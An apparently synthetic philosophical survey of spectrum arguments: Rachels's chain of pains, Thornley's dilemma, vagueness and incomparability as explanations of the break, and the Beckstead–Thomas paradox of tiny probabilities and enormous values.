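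People sometimes infer a discontinuity in value from the chain itself, as Dale Dorsey did with a series of harms running from the loss of a life to a headache. In *No argument against the continuity of value* (2010), Broome replied that this inference commits what he now calls the Continuum Fallacy. He thinks philosophers who understand the fallacy should feel no discomfort about a step where no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one. That conclusion is premature for pains, because his asymptote avoids the mathematical jump but still leaves the four deals.

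### Thornley's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that the break should not lead anyone to adopt the opposite, *Archimedean* view, because that view has a similar break. Archimedean views imply that enough lives of any good kind can make a population better than any other.

He starts with lexical views about populations. In a simple version, each life has one number for higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. We add up each number separately across a population and compare the totals for higher goods first. If wonderful lives contain some higher goods and lives barely worth living contain none, one wonderful life is better than any number of lives barely worth living. But a finite series of tiny changes, such as one more second of pain, leads from the first kind of life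 to the second. If populations are completely ordered, some life in the series is better than any number of lives like the next one, even though the two may differ by only one second of pain.

Lexicalists can reply that the second change matters more than it seems, because it removes the last of the higher goods and so makes the life much worse. Thornley answers that the two lives are still nearly identical in every other respect. If lexicalists give up completeness instead, they have to say that no number of the slightly worse lives is better than one of the slightly better lives.

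Thornley's series for Archimedeans begins with a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries. Each later life has one more second of pain than the one before, until the lives are bad. Archimedeans also believe that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. If every comparison has an answer, an assumption called completeness, then one extra second of pain must turn a good life into one that is not good, and any number of lives without that second is better than any number with it. Archimedeans can avoid this by giving up completeness, but Thornley proves, with a further assumption, that they then face a stranger result. For any heaven, however wonderful, and any hell, however terrible, some number of neutral lives is both not worse than the heaven and not better than the hell.

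This parallel is weaker for Rachels's chain, because every history in it is bad and no step crosses from good to bad. Baker (2025) argues in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* that a break between bad and neutral lives has a natural explanation, since no amount of a bad thing is better than any amount of something that is not bad, but that a break between two kinds of terrible life has no such explanation. Baker also thinks that ten billion lives that fall just short of hellish are clearly worse than one hellish life. So although Thornley shows that Archimedeans also need a sharp turning point somewhere, theirs is easier to accept than one between two almost equally intense pains.

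### Should we accept the break?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed about what to conclude from their proof. One option is to deny that small worsenings can ever add up to superiority, and so reject the endpoint judgement. The other is to accept that a thing can be weakly superior to something only slightly worse. In their later article, they suggest that the second option suits theories on which a good life consists of several kinds of goods. They find it harder to accept for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, as Rachels's pains do. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, considers it an open question whether superiority between neighbours is a problem at all.

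Pummer suggests that accepting Hangnails for Torture, the claim that a long enough hangnail is worse than two years of torture, may be the least bad option. He contrasts it with the conclusion that someone with a single hair is not bald, which arguably nobody who understands the word "bald" could believe. Many people who understand "worse than" do accept Hangnails for Torture.

Accepting it does not require anyone to rank Rachels's last history, Z, below his first, A. Z lasts 10⁵⁰ years, and someone can judge it better than a year of agony but still believe that an even longer mild pain would be worse. Suppose that, for pains of a year or more, duration counts by the same weights as in the earlier example of felt duration, with 1 for the first year and 1 more for each doubling. Multiply this weight by the intensity to get the badness. If A is 200 times as intense as Z, and every step cuts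 the intensity by the same percentage, the chain looks like this:

| History | Years | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 162 | 1,237 |
| C | 10⁴ | 131 | 1,870 |
| D | 10⁶ | 106 | 2,217 |
| E | 10⁸ | 86 | 2,363 |
| F | 10¹⁰ | 69 | 2,372 |
| G | 10¹² | 56 | 2,291 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ | 1 | 167 |

Under this rule, Z is better than A, and the first five steps are all changes for the worse. The first step to fail is the one from F to G, where both pains last at least ten billion years. It fails only because Rachels's factor of a hundred is too small, since about 2.7 trillion years at G's intensity would be worse than F. Badness has no ceiling at any intensity, so the rule satisfies Tradeoffs and matches Hare's view of the four deals. It also implies that about 8 × 10⁵⁹ years of Z's mild pain would be worse than the year of agony.

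The rule has its own drawbacks. It violates Independence, and late in the chain a hundredfold increase in duration makes a pain only a little worse, which Pummer would dislike. But it preserves the comparison between a hundred years of terrible pain and 10,000 years of slightly milder pain, whereas the asymptote formulas had to reject either that comparison or the next one. It can do so because it drops the claim that *no* duration of mild pain would be bad enough. That claim is much harder to support than the judgement that Z is better than A. Most people who prefer Z to A would probably say the same if Z lasted 10⁶⁰ years, but nobody can tell 10⁵⁰ years from 10⁶⁰ by imagining them, so their answer is weak evidence that the preference would survive every increase in duration.

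## Can vagueness or incomparability explain the break?

Every formula or threshold that blocks Rachels's chain breaks it at an exact step. For example, under the rule that counts every doubling of duration equally, history F is worse than E, but G is better than F. It is hard to believe that the order changes at one precise point between pains that feel almost the same.

Two proposals are meant to make the break more believable. The first is that "worse than" is vague, so some step fails but no particular step definitely does. The second is that some neighbouring pains in the sequence are incomparable, so the longer one is neither worse nor better than the one before it.

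### The sorites paradox

Vagueness is a natural explanation to consider because the chain resembles an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives a version about height. The first person in a line is 2.5 metres tall, and each person is a millimetre shorter than the one before. The first person is clearly tall, and a single millimetre cannot make the difference between being tall and not. So the second person is tall, and the third, and so on down to someone of 1.5 metres. Philosophers usually say the argument fails because "tall" is vague, but they disagree about how vagueness makes it fail.

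Comparisons can be vague too. It may be vague whether one head is hairier than another, because some hairs are half detached, or because nothing settles how much the number of hairs matters compared with their distribution. Similarly, it may be vague how much the intensity of a pain matters compared with its duration.

Rachels, Parfit and Temkin all deny that a spectrum argument is a sorites. Rachels and Parfit point out that each step in a sorites seems to make no difference, since a tall person who loses a millimetre is still tall. Each step in Rachels's chain does seem to make a difference, because it makes things worse. Temkin objects that the chain runs in the wrong direction for a sorites. In a sorites about height, each person in a line is slightly shorter than the one before, so it is no surprise that the people eventually stop being tall. Rachels's histories seem to get worse and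 worse, yet the last is not worse than the first, as if the people in the line got taller and taller until they were no longer tall.

### A chain that hides a sorites

Thomas replies with a chain of pleasures that has the features these philosophers point to but is a disguised sorites. Each pleasure has a constant intensity. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive, and no pleasure outdoes itself.

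A sequence of pleasures begins with an ecstatic one. Each later pleasure is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long, and the last is barely noticeable. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. Its total intensity is greater, because the duration doubles while the intensity falls by much less than half. It also seems to be ecstatic for at least as long, because such a slight drop surely can't turn ecstasy into something else. By transitivity, the last pleasure outdoes the first. But the last pleasure is never ecstatic, so it does not outdo the first.

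The trade-off premise in this argument is that for any pleasure in the chain, some pleasure at the next intensity down is better. Thomas shows that this is equivalent to the sorites premise that if one intensity is ecstatic, so is the next one down.

- If the sorites premise is true, two neighbouring intensities are either both ecstatic or both not. In either case, a long enough pleasure at the lower intensity outdoes any given pleasure at the higher one.
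- If the sorites premise is false, some intensity is ecstatic and the next one down is not. No pleasure at the lower intensity is then ecstatic for as long as a pleasure at the higher one, so none outdoes it.

Whatever solves the sorites for "ecstatic" therefore also solves this spectrum argument.

Thomas illustrates a solution with *supervaluationism*, a theory on which a vague word can be made precise in several admissible ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and borderline otherwise. For example, suppose the lowest ecstatic intensity could be 90, 80 or 70. The table shows whether each pleasure in a short chain outdoes the one before.

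| Step | Ecstasy starts at 90 | Ecstasy starts at 80 | Ecstasy starts at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour at 100 to 2 hours at 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From 2 hours at 90 to 4 hours at 80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| From 4 hours at 80 to 8 hours at 70 | Yes | No | Yes |
| From 8 hours at 70 to 16 hours at 60 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every column contains a "no", so it is true that some step fails. But no row is all "no", so it is not true of any particular step that it fails. Supervaluationists accept that there is a cut-off but deny that it has a determinate place.

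If the intensities were more finely spaced, each step would hold on almost every way of making "ecstatic" precise. Thomas calls such a step *nearly true* and suggests that people find it compelling because nearly true claims are hard to tell from true ones. A conclusion drawn from two or three nearly true premises is usually nearly true as well, but over a long chain the small shortfalls add up.

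This chain also answers the objections. Each step seems to make a difference, as Rachels and Parfit require, but vagueness is still the right diagnosis. It answers Temkin's objection because the number of ways of making "ecstatic" precise on which a pleasure is better than the first one declines steadily along the chain. In the table, 2 hours at 90 is better than the first pleasure on all three, 4 hours at 80 on two, 8 hours at 70 on one, and 16 hours at 60 on none.

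### Is "worse than" vague in the same way?

The example proves that vagueness can defuse a spectrum argument, but Rachels's might still be different. Thomas's main evidence against this is that every spectrum argument contains a sorites argument. In a version about pain, call an intensity *bad enough* if some duration of it would be worse than a year of agony. The first intensity below agony is bad enough. If one intensity is bad enough, so is the next one down, by the trade-off premise and transitivity. So the intensity of a hangnail is bad enough. This looks just like the argument about height, and the standard diagnosis would be that "bad enough" is vague because "worse than" is.

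Broome replies that a sorites can arise without vagueness. He imagines a row of coins, each heavier than the next by too little for even the best scales to detect. If one coin is above the average weight, it seems that the next one must be too, yet the last coin is clearly below average. "Above the average weight" is a sharp term, so the row contains a cut-off, but nobody can find it. In Broome's view, an asymptote can divide the levels of wellbeing in a population chain just as sharply.

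The coin example shows that a sorites does not prove vagueness. But in that example we know that the scales miss a tiny difference in weight. Broome does not identify a corresponding fact that would put the asymptote at one level instead of a slightly lower one. He may not need to, since he claims only that the ranking *could* be sharp.

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Ruth Chang says she thinks vagueness is the wrong kind of explanation. She imagines a man named Herbert whose hair is so thin that it is vague whether he is bald. If we had to classify him, we could toss a coin. But a coin toss would not settle whether a world with twice as many people, whose lives are slightly less good, is better than the original world, because the question would still be open to argument. Chang calls what remains unsettled "resolutional remainder".

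This objection is not decisive, because the fact that people can argue seriously about a question does not rule out vagueness. Chang accepts that it can be vague whether a life with a great deal of suffering and one moderate achievement is a good life, and people could argue seriously about that too.

More seriously, vagueness does not remove the break. Suppose that each way of making "worse than" precise gives a complete and transitive ranking, and that a year of agony is worse than any duration of a hangnail on all of these rankings. Then, by the theorem of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, each ranking includes some pain that is worse, in a large enough amount, than any amount of the next, slightly milder pain. Vagueness only makes it indeterminate which pain this is.

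Thomas admits that a cut-off is implausible but argues that it is not an extra problem for his view, since supervaluationists already accept one for words like "tall". The cut-off in the pain chain seems somewhat harder to accept, though, because it determines whether billions of extra years can outweigh a slight reduction in intensity, whereas little depends on whether a borderline person counts as tall.

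### Incomparable neighbours

Other philosophers hold that some history in the chain is incomparable with its predecessor rather than worse than it. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, responded along these lines to Temkin and Rachels, and Parfit later made a similar proposal about populations.

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop Parfit's proposal. They start with the rankings a person could permissibly have, given some freedom in how to weigh different considerations. One thing is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the permissible rankings disagree, the two things are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in their terminology. For example, Einstein and Bach are plausibly incomparable as geniuses, because nothing determines how scientific achievement weighs against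 musical achievement.

A single incomparable step is not enough to avoid the inconsistency if the last history, Z, is better than the first, A. Suppose the step from M to N is the only incomparable one and every other step is a change for the worse. Then A is better than or identical to M, and N is better than or identical to Z. Since Z is better than A, transitivity implies that N is better than M, so M and N are comparable after all. Hájek and Rabinowicz credit Handfield with this result and with showing that two incomparable steps are enough to avoid the inconsistency.

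Even if a chain has several incomparable steps, making its pains longer may be enough to remove the incomparability. Suppose there are two permissible ways to measure how bad a pain is. One multiplies its duration by its intensity, and the other multiplies its duration by the square of its intensity. To keep the numbers simple, the chain below has only three pains, each half as intense as the one before.

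| Chain | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years | Intensity² × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| | 50 | 3 | 150 | 7,500 |
| | 25 | 9 | 225 | 5,625 |
| Lengthened | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| | 50 | 5 | 250 | 12,500 |
| | 25 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |

In the original chain, each pain is worse than the one before by one measure and better by the other, so the neighbours are incomparable. In the lengthened chain, each pain is worse than the one before by both measures, so 25 years of the mildest pain are worse than a year of the most intense. Halving the intensity reduces its square to a quarter, so any increase in duration of more than four times, such as Rachels's factor of a hundred, would remove the incomparability.

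Incomparability blocks the argument only if, at some step, the two pains remain incomparable however long the milder one lasts. Philosophers call this *persistent* or *radical* incomparability. Anyone who accepts the endpoint judgement needs it, because Pummer's proof would otherwise lead to the conclusion that a hangnail can be worse than the year of agony.

Persistent incomparability is stranger than the ordinary kind, which a large enough improvement on one side can end. If Bach had written ten times as many masterpieces, he might have been a greater genius than an artist with whom he is now incomparable. But if the incomparability is persistent, then at some point in Rachels's chain a slightly milder pain would not be worse than the more intense one even if it lasted a billion times as long.

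Chang prefers to say that the neighbours are *on a par*. On her view, parity is a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Herlitz (2020), in *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency*, argues that parity blocks spectrum arguments only if it both "admits of persistency" and is "weakly non-persistent". Roughly, some cases of parity must survive any increase in quantity, and others must not. As an example of a case that does not survive, a year at intensity 100 might be on a par with thirteen months at 96, even though a hundred years at 96 would be worse than the year at 100.

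### Almost worse

If some neighbours in the chain are incomparable, it is puzzling that every step looks like a change for the worse. People who compare Bach with Einstein feel unsure or disagree with one another, whereas people who compare neighbours in a spectrum argument would all have to be mistaken in the same direction.

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain this by saying that incomparability comes in degrees. Einstein may be incomparable with Bach, but it is easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, easier still to rank him above Schumann, and obvious that he was a greater genius than Salieri. They call one thing *almost better* than another if it is higher in nearly all permissible rankings but not all, which is easy to mistake for being better.

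Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz prove this with a model of four populations that works equally well for pains. Suppose a chain runs from agony to severe, moderate and then mild pain, and each pain lasts much longer than the one before. Each permissible ranking has a threshold, and no pain below it, however long, is as bad as any pain above it. If two pains are on the same side of the threshold, the longer one is worse.

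| Ranking | Threshold | From worst to least bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between moderate and mild | Moderate, severe, agony, mild |
| 2 | Between severe and moderate | Severe, agony, mild, moderate |
| 3 | Between agony and severe | Agony, mild, moderate, severe |

Severe pain is worse than agony on two of the three rankings, moderate pain is worse than severe pain on two, and mild pain is worse than moderate pain on two. But agony is worse than mild pain on all three. So agony is worse than mild pain, although each step from agony down to mild pain is almost a change for the worse.

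Two thirds is a low threshold for "almost", but the share can be higher in a longer chain. With n histories, (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the rankings can support each step. For Rachels's 26 histories, that is 24 out of 25, or 96 per cent. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare this with Condorcet's voting paradox, in which a majority prefers each option to the one before, but another majority prefers the first to the last. Here all the rankings, not just a majority, place the first history above the last.

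An example about people who spend their lives listening to music motivates the thresholds. The first population listens to Bach, a larger one to Strauss, a still larger one to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge one to the local army band. Everyone agrees that real music gives way to muzak at some point, and that no number of lives of muzak can make up for the loss. They disagree about whether the change comes after Bach, Strauss or Kenny G.

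Every complete and transitive ranking that reverses the chain from end to end must break it at some step. A smooth formula can produce this break without a sudden jump, although smooth formulas may all break the chain in the same place.

For example, suppose the permissible rankings all use the formula i · t / (c + t), with different values of c between 1 and 99. Each ranks a year of agony as worse than any hangnail. If Rachels's first four histories again have intensities of 100, 96, 92 and 88, all these rankings place D above C, however long D lasts, so the step from C to D is not even almost a change for the worse.

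Every step gets 96 per cent support only if the breaks are spread evenly along the chain. Rankings with sudden jumps can meet this condition if their thresholds lie in 25 different places. Other smooth formulas may do better than this one, but an account that uses jumps is open to Pummer's complaint that jumps give a slight difference in intensity too much importance.

Thomas agrees that incomparability alone does not explain why the steps look right, and suggests combining it with vagueness. It could then be true that some pair of neighbours in the chain is on a par, but nearly true of each step that the later neighbour is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that a supporter of vagueness can also use their model, by treating its rankings as ways of making "better than" precise. One of two neighbours may then be better, with it being indeterminate which, whereas on Hájek and Rabinowicz's own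 interpretation neither is better and they are not equally good.

Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness and incomparability are different possibilities. Broome's Collapsing Argument (1997) was meant to show that relations such as parity and incommensurability cannot exist. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) revise its central principle in *A more plausible collapsing principle* to avoid a common type of counterexample. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability and presents a model that includes both. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues without using Broome's principle that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incomparability. The dispute makes little difference to Rachels's chain, because on both accounts every ranking must contain a break if the rankings are complete.

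### When truth comes in degrees

In Thomas's account, the steps are nearly true, so a comparison can be more or less true. Knutsson studies how transitivity works for such comparisons using *many-valued logic*, in which a sentence's truth can be any number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). He leaves open whether vagueness is involved.

Knutsson asks whether superiority between the first and last pains in a chain still requires superiority at some step, as it does in ordinary logic. The answer depends on which version of transitivity holds for "at least as bad as". The table compares four versions when "A is at least as bad as B" and "B is at least as bad as C" are each true to degree 0.9.

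| Version of transitivity | Degree to which A must be at least as bad as C | If superiority between the first and last pains is completely true | If it is true only to a high degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | At least 0.9 | It is completely true at some step | It is at least as true at some step |
| Product | At least 0.81 | It is completely true at some step | It can be less true at every step |
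| Sensitive | More than 0 | It is completely true at some step if there are finitely many degrees, but not necessarily if there are infinitely many | It can be less true at every step |
| Sum minus one | At least 0.8 | It can be less than completely true at every step | It can be less true at every step |

The entries that say "can be less" require enough degrees of truth, and five are enough for all of them. Knutsson also considers three versions stronger than the minimum version and gets the same results.

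The minimum version is perhaps the most widely used, but Knutsson finds it doubtful. Toothache and nausea are so different that it might be true to degree 0.25 that 100 days of toothache are at least as bad as 100 days of nausea, and also true to degree 0.25 that 100 days of nausea are at least as bad as 101 days of toothache. The minimum version then implies that it is true to at least degree 0.25 that 100 days of toothache are at least as bad as 101, which seems completely false. The product and sensitive versions also imply that this claim is true to some degree.

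A critic of superiority can avoid this problem by applying transitivity only to three different kinds of pain. Knutsson thinks the product version might be acceptable with this restriction, and that it is the most promising way to make a convincing argument. Even then, a defender of the endpoint judgement can say that superiority between agony and a hangnail is true only to a high degree. Knutsson leaves open whether some step would still have to be implausibly close to superiority.

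The versions give very different results over a long chain. Suppose that each of Rachels's 25 steps is true to degree 0.96 and that the same rules apply to "worse than". On the minimum version, "Z is worse than A" is true to at least degree 0.96. On the product version, the lower limit is 0.96²⁵, or about 0.36. On the sum-minus-one version, the limit is 0, so the claim can be completely false.

This happens in the model with 25 rankings. Each step holds on 24 of them, but Z is worse than A on none. If truth is a share of rankings, the sum-minus-one version of transitivity always holds, because if two steps each hold on 90 per cent of rankings, both must hold together on at least 80 per cent. So anyone who explains near-truth this way has a version of transitivity that does not force the conclusion.

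### Are vagueness and incomparability needed?

Broome argues that incomparability contributes nothing to blocking the Repugnant Conclusion. He starts by arguing that if a population is only almost better than its predecessor, we could raise its members' wellbeing until it is better, adjust the later populations in the same way, and add more populations at the end if necessary. In a chain of pains, we could similarly make a pain slightly more intense. These changes would all fail if every such chain still contained an incomparability somewhere, but Broome asks what could make it persist.

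He answers that the asymptote rules out the conclusion by itself. If the boundary around the histories worse than a year of agony had no asymptote, any pain would eventually cross it, so no incomparability with the year of agony could persist. If the boundary levels off above the hangnail, no hangnail can cross it, whether the histories on the other side are better than the year of agony or incomparable with it.

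Broome is right about the logic, but the asymptote does not explain much either. Saying that the boundary levels off above the hangnail is close to restating that no hangnail, however long, is worse than the year of agony. It does not explain why extra time can no longer make up for lower intensity. In *Persistent Value Relations*, Andersson and Garcia (2025) try to explain superiority, along with "stubborn" forms of equality and parity, through the inherent properties of the things compared. This kind of explanation seems more promising for virtue and pleasure than for two pains that differ only slightly in intensity.

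Hájek and Rabinowicz also want to explain why the steps are tempting. Broome thinks the temptation should disappear once we notice that an asymptote is possible, but his explanation of the temptation does not cover the particular comparisons in Rachels's table. "Almost worse" could explain these judgements if the permissible rankings break the chain in enough different places.

Chang has a separate objection to incomparability, based on her Small Uni-Dimensional Difference Principle. According to this principle, if two things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. For example, 10,000 years of pain at intensity 96 is clearly worse than a hundred years at the same intensity. Reducing the intensity of the longer pain from 96 to 92 is a small change in one respect, so by Chang's principle the two pains are still comparable.

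But the principle resembles the premise of a sorites. On this principle, a small change cannot make the difference between comparable and incomparable, just as a millimetre supposedly cannot make the difference between tall and not tall. Someone who distrusts the small steps in Rachels's chain has a similar reason to distrust the principle. Chang adds that if neighbours in the chain were incomparable, a person would have no justified choice between them, which she finds implausible for choices like these.

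In *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments*, Andersson (2026) distinguishes two ways to reject the trade-off premise. A conservative rejection stays closer to the intuition behind the premise, and philosophers often combine it with parity or incomparability. A radical rejection seems to depart further from that intuition, but Andersson argues that it is more plausible because parity and incomparability do not give a satisfying response to spectrum arguments.

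If the ranking is complete, with no parity or incomparability, rejecting the premise again implies superiority between neighbouring intensities. If the premise fails for a hundred years at intensity 96, for example, every duration at 92 must be *better* than those hundred years.

Persistent incomparability avoids that verdict, but it still contradicts the conviction behind most of the resistance to breaking the chain, which is that a billion years of a terrible pain are worse than a century of a slightly more intense one. A person who calls the two incomparable denies this as firmly as a person who says that the billion years are better.

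## Does the same reversal arise when each step lowers a probability?

There is no agreed scale for the intensity of pain, so a critic of Rachels's chain can always suspect that one of its "slight" reductions is larger than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas built a chain that avoids this problem by lowering a probability instead, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

Suppose Ann is dying and knows there is no afterlife. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and the devil keeps offering swaps. Each new ticket gives ten times as many years as the last, with 0.999 times the probability. Ann makes 50,000 swaps within an hour.

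| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5.3 × 10²¹ |

The final chance is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻²², so Ann almost certainly dies that night. Each swap seemed like an improvement, since ten times as much life seems to more than make up for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of getting it. But the last ticket does not seem better than a guaranteed year.

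### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every ranking of such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. In a *Summary* of their paper, Francis gives everyday examples of two. It would be too timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery.

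| Feature | In plain terms | Precise definition |
|---|---|---|
| Timidity | Sometimes no increase in a prize, however vast, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability | On any standard for when two probabilities are close, there are a finite prize x and close probabilities p > q such that x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q, for every finite prize y |
| Recklessness | A tiny chance of something enormous can be better than any sure thing | For every finite prize x and every probability p above zero, there is a finite prize y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure |
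| Non-transitivity | "Better than" does not always carry over | There are gambles A, B and C such that A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C |

The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that a ranking is not timid. Then there is some standard of closeness on which a large enough increase in the prize always outweighs a drop from one probability to another that is close to it.
2. Start with any prize x for sure. Lower the probability slightly and increase the prize until the new gamble is better.
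3. Repeat this until the probability has fallen to any chosen level p, however tiny.
4. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than x for sure. Since x and p could be anything, the ranking is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas require that the probabilities close to any given one include everything within some distance on either side. This answers the Zeno objection to step 3, that the drops could shrink as the chain approaches some probability, so that the chain never gets past it. Once the chain is near that probability, one drop takes it there and another takes it below.

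Their standard of closeness can depend on the probability but not on the size of the prize. A ranking is therefore timid if the drop in probability it accepts has to shrink as the prize grows, even if it always accepts some small enough drop. The fixed-step and shrinking-step readings differ in the same way, but with an accumulated pain in place of the prize.

### What changes when probability replaces intensity

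| | Rachels's chain | The devil's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| What falls | Intensity | Probability |
| What grows | Duration, a hundredfold at each step | Duration, tenfold at each step |
| Size of each drop | "Slight", on a scale nobody has agreed | Exactly 0.1 per cent of the current probability |
| Bottom of the scale | No pain | No chance |
| What people compare | Histories | Gambles over histories |

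Probability has a natural zero and a well-understood scale, so a cut of 0.1 per cent means the same at every point in the chain. Repeated cuts of a fixed percentage never bring the probability to zero, but they eventually take it below any positive level. A defender of the endpoint judgement therefore can't argue that the probability never gets low enough.

The drops can be even smaller. Another *Summary* describes a version by Hayden Wilkinson in which each gamble has 0.999999 times the probability of the one before. About 48 million such steps would lower the probability to one in 10²¹.

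Beckstead and Thomas also point out that no natural line divides high probabilities from low ones. In a chain of pains, someone might look for a special point where agony ends, as in the example of music turning into muzak. It is much harder to believe that anything special happens between probabilities of 0.3000 and 0.2997.

### How bounded utility stops the swaps

*Expected utility theory* gives every outcome a number, its utility. To value a gamble, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. If each year of happy life adds the same utility, every swap multiplies the expected utility by 9.99, so Ann should accept them all.

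She should stop early if utility has an upper limit. Suppose that t extra years have a utility of t / (100 + t), and that dying tonight has a utility of 0. More life is always better, but the utility never reaches 1. A ticket for t years that works with probability p is then worth

p · t / (100 + t)

This is the pain formula i · t / (1 + t) with p in place of i and 100 in place of 1.

| Swaps | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
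|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

The sixth swap is the first to make Ann's ticket worse. A life of 100,000 extra years already has slightly more than 99.9 per cent of the greatest possible utility, so no number of additional years can make up for losing another 0.1 per cent of the probability. If Ann kept swapping, then after 4,613 swaps her ticket would be worse than the original year.

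Within expected utility theory, only a limit of this kind can prevent recklessness. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability p, some prize has more than 1/p times the utility of a given sure thing, so a chance p of that prize is better. Beckstead and Thomas add that aversion to risk does not remove the need for a limit in the best-known rival theory, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Her theory replaces p with a weight r(p), which can be much smaller than p. But r(p) is still above zero, so a prize with enough utility still makes the gamble better than the sure thing.

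There is also a middle position, like the one that ranked Rachels's Z above A without setting a limit on the badness of mild pain. Suppose that a year of happy life has a value of 1 and each doubling of the years adds 1. The first 999 swaps are then improvements. The thousandth makes the ticket worse, although it would be an improvement if the devil multiplied the years by slightly more than ten. After about 10,450 swaps, the ticket is worse than the original year, and after 50,000 it is worth almost nothing.

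This rule agrees with common sense about the devil's last ticket, but it is reckless because its values have no upper limit. The same tiny chance would be better than the sure year if the ticket gave more than about 2 to the power of 5.3 × 10²¹ years. Someone who finds that unacceptable must object to tiny chances of any finite prize, not only to the devil's last ticket.

### Problems for timid rankings

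Beckstead and Thomas find each of the devil's swaps attractive, but they also rely on examples, one of which uses a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already extremely close to the upper limit, the extra years in B add less utility than one second of misery takes away, so A is better. This is Hare's candy-bar example with happiness and misery reversed. We cannot explain the result away by distrusting tiny probabilities, because the example contains none.

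In another example, a rescue depends on a raffle. Mechanism P saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Suppose someone makes the timid judgement that saving more lives, however many, with probability 0.099 would be no better. P₁ saves 10,000 lives with probability 0.099 and 999 lives with probability 0.001. It seems much better than P, because if the winning ticket comes up, it will probably save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer. P₂ saves 100,000 or 998 lives with the same probabilities, and so on. P₁₀₀₀ saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. If each step is an improvement, then by transitivity P₁₀₀₀ is better than P, which contradicts the timid judgement. To keep that judgement, one would have to say that at some step, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing one life outweighs a 9.9 per cent chance of saving ten times as many.

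Timid rankings can also depend on distant events that nobody can influence. Suppose q is less than a trillionth of p, and N is a trillion times n. The table shows how many good lives each of two options leads to.

| | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

B gives n lives with probability p + q, while C gives a vastly larger number, N, with the slightly lower probability p. A timid ranking will imply in some case like this that C is not better. Now suppose that the n lives that B gives with probability p are in another galaxy and will exist with that probability whatever we do. The choice is then between a chance q of creating n lives and a chance p of creating N lives. C offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, yet the ranking still implies that C is not better.

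Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt and accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. His later article, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers would rather ignore very small probabilities than limit the value of life. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring them in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas reply that whether a probability is small can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may be likely, while each exact way those years could go is extremely unlikely. If we ignored every one of those ways, we would ignore the ten years altogether.

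They repair the proposal by ignoring only the extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. For example, if the cut-off is one in 100,000, we ignore the best outcomes when the chance of doing at least that well is below the cut-off. But two gambles just either side of the cut-off then differ enormously in value. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

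The cut-off does not help Ann much either. If she counts every year equally and ignores chances below one in 100,000, she should accept the first 11,507 swaps. That leaves her with a ticket that works about once in 100,000 times, so she will still almost certainly die that night. A much higher cut-off would protect her, but it would also make her ignore risks that most people take seriously.

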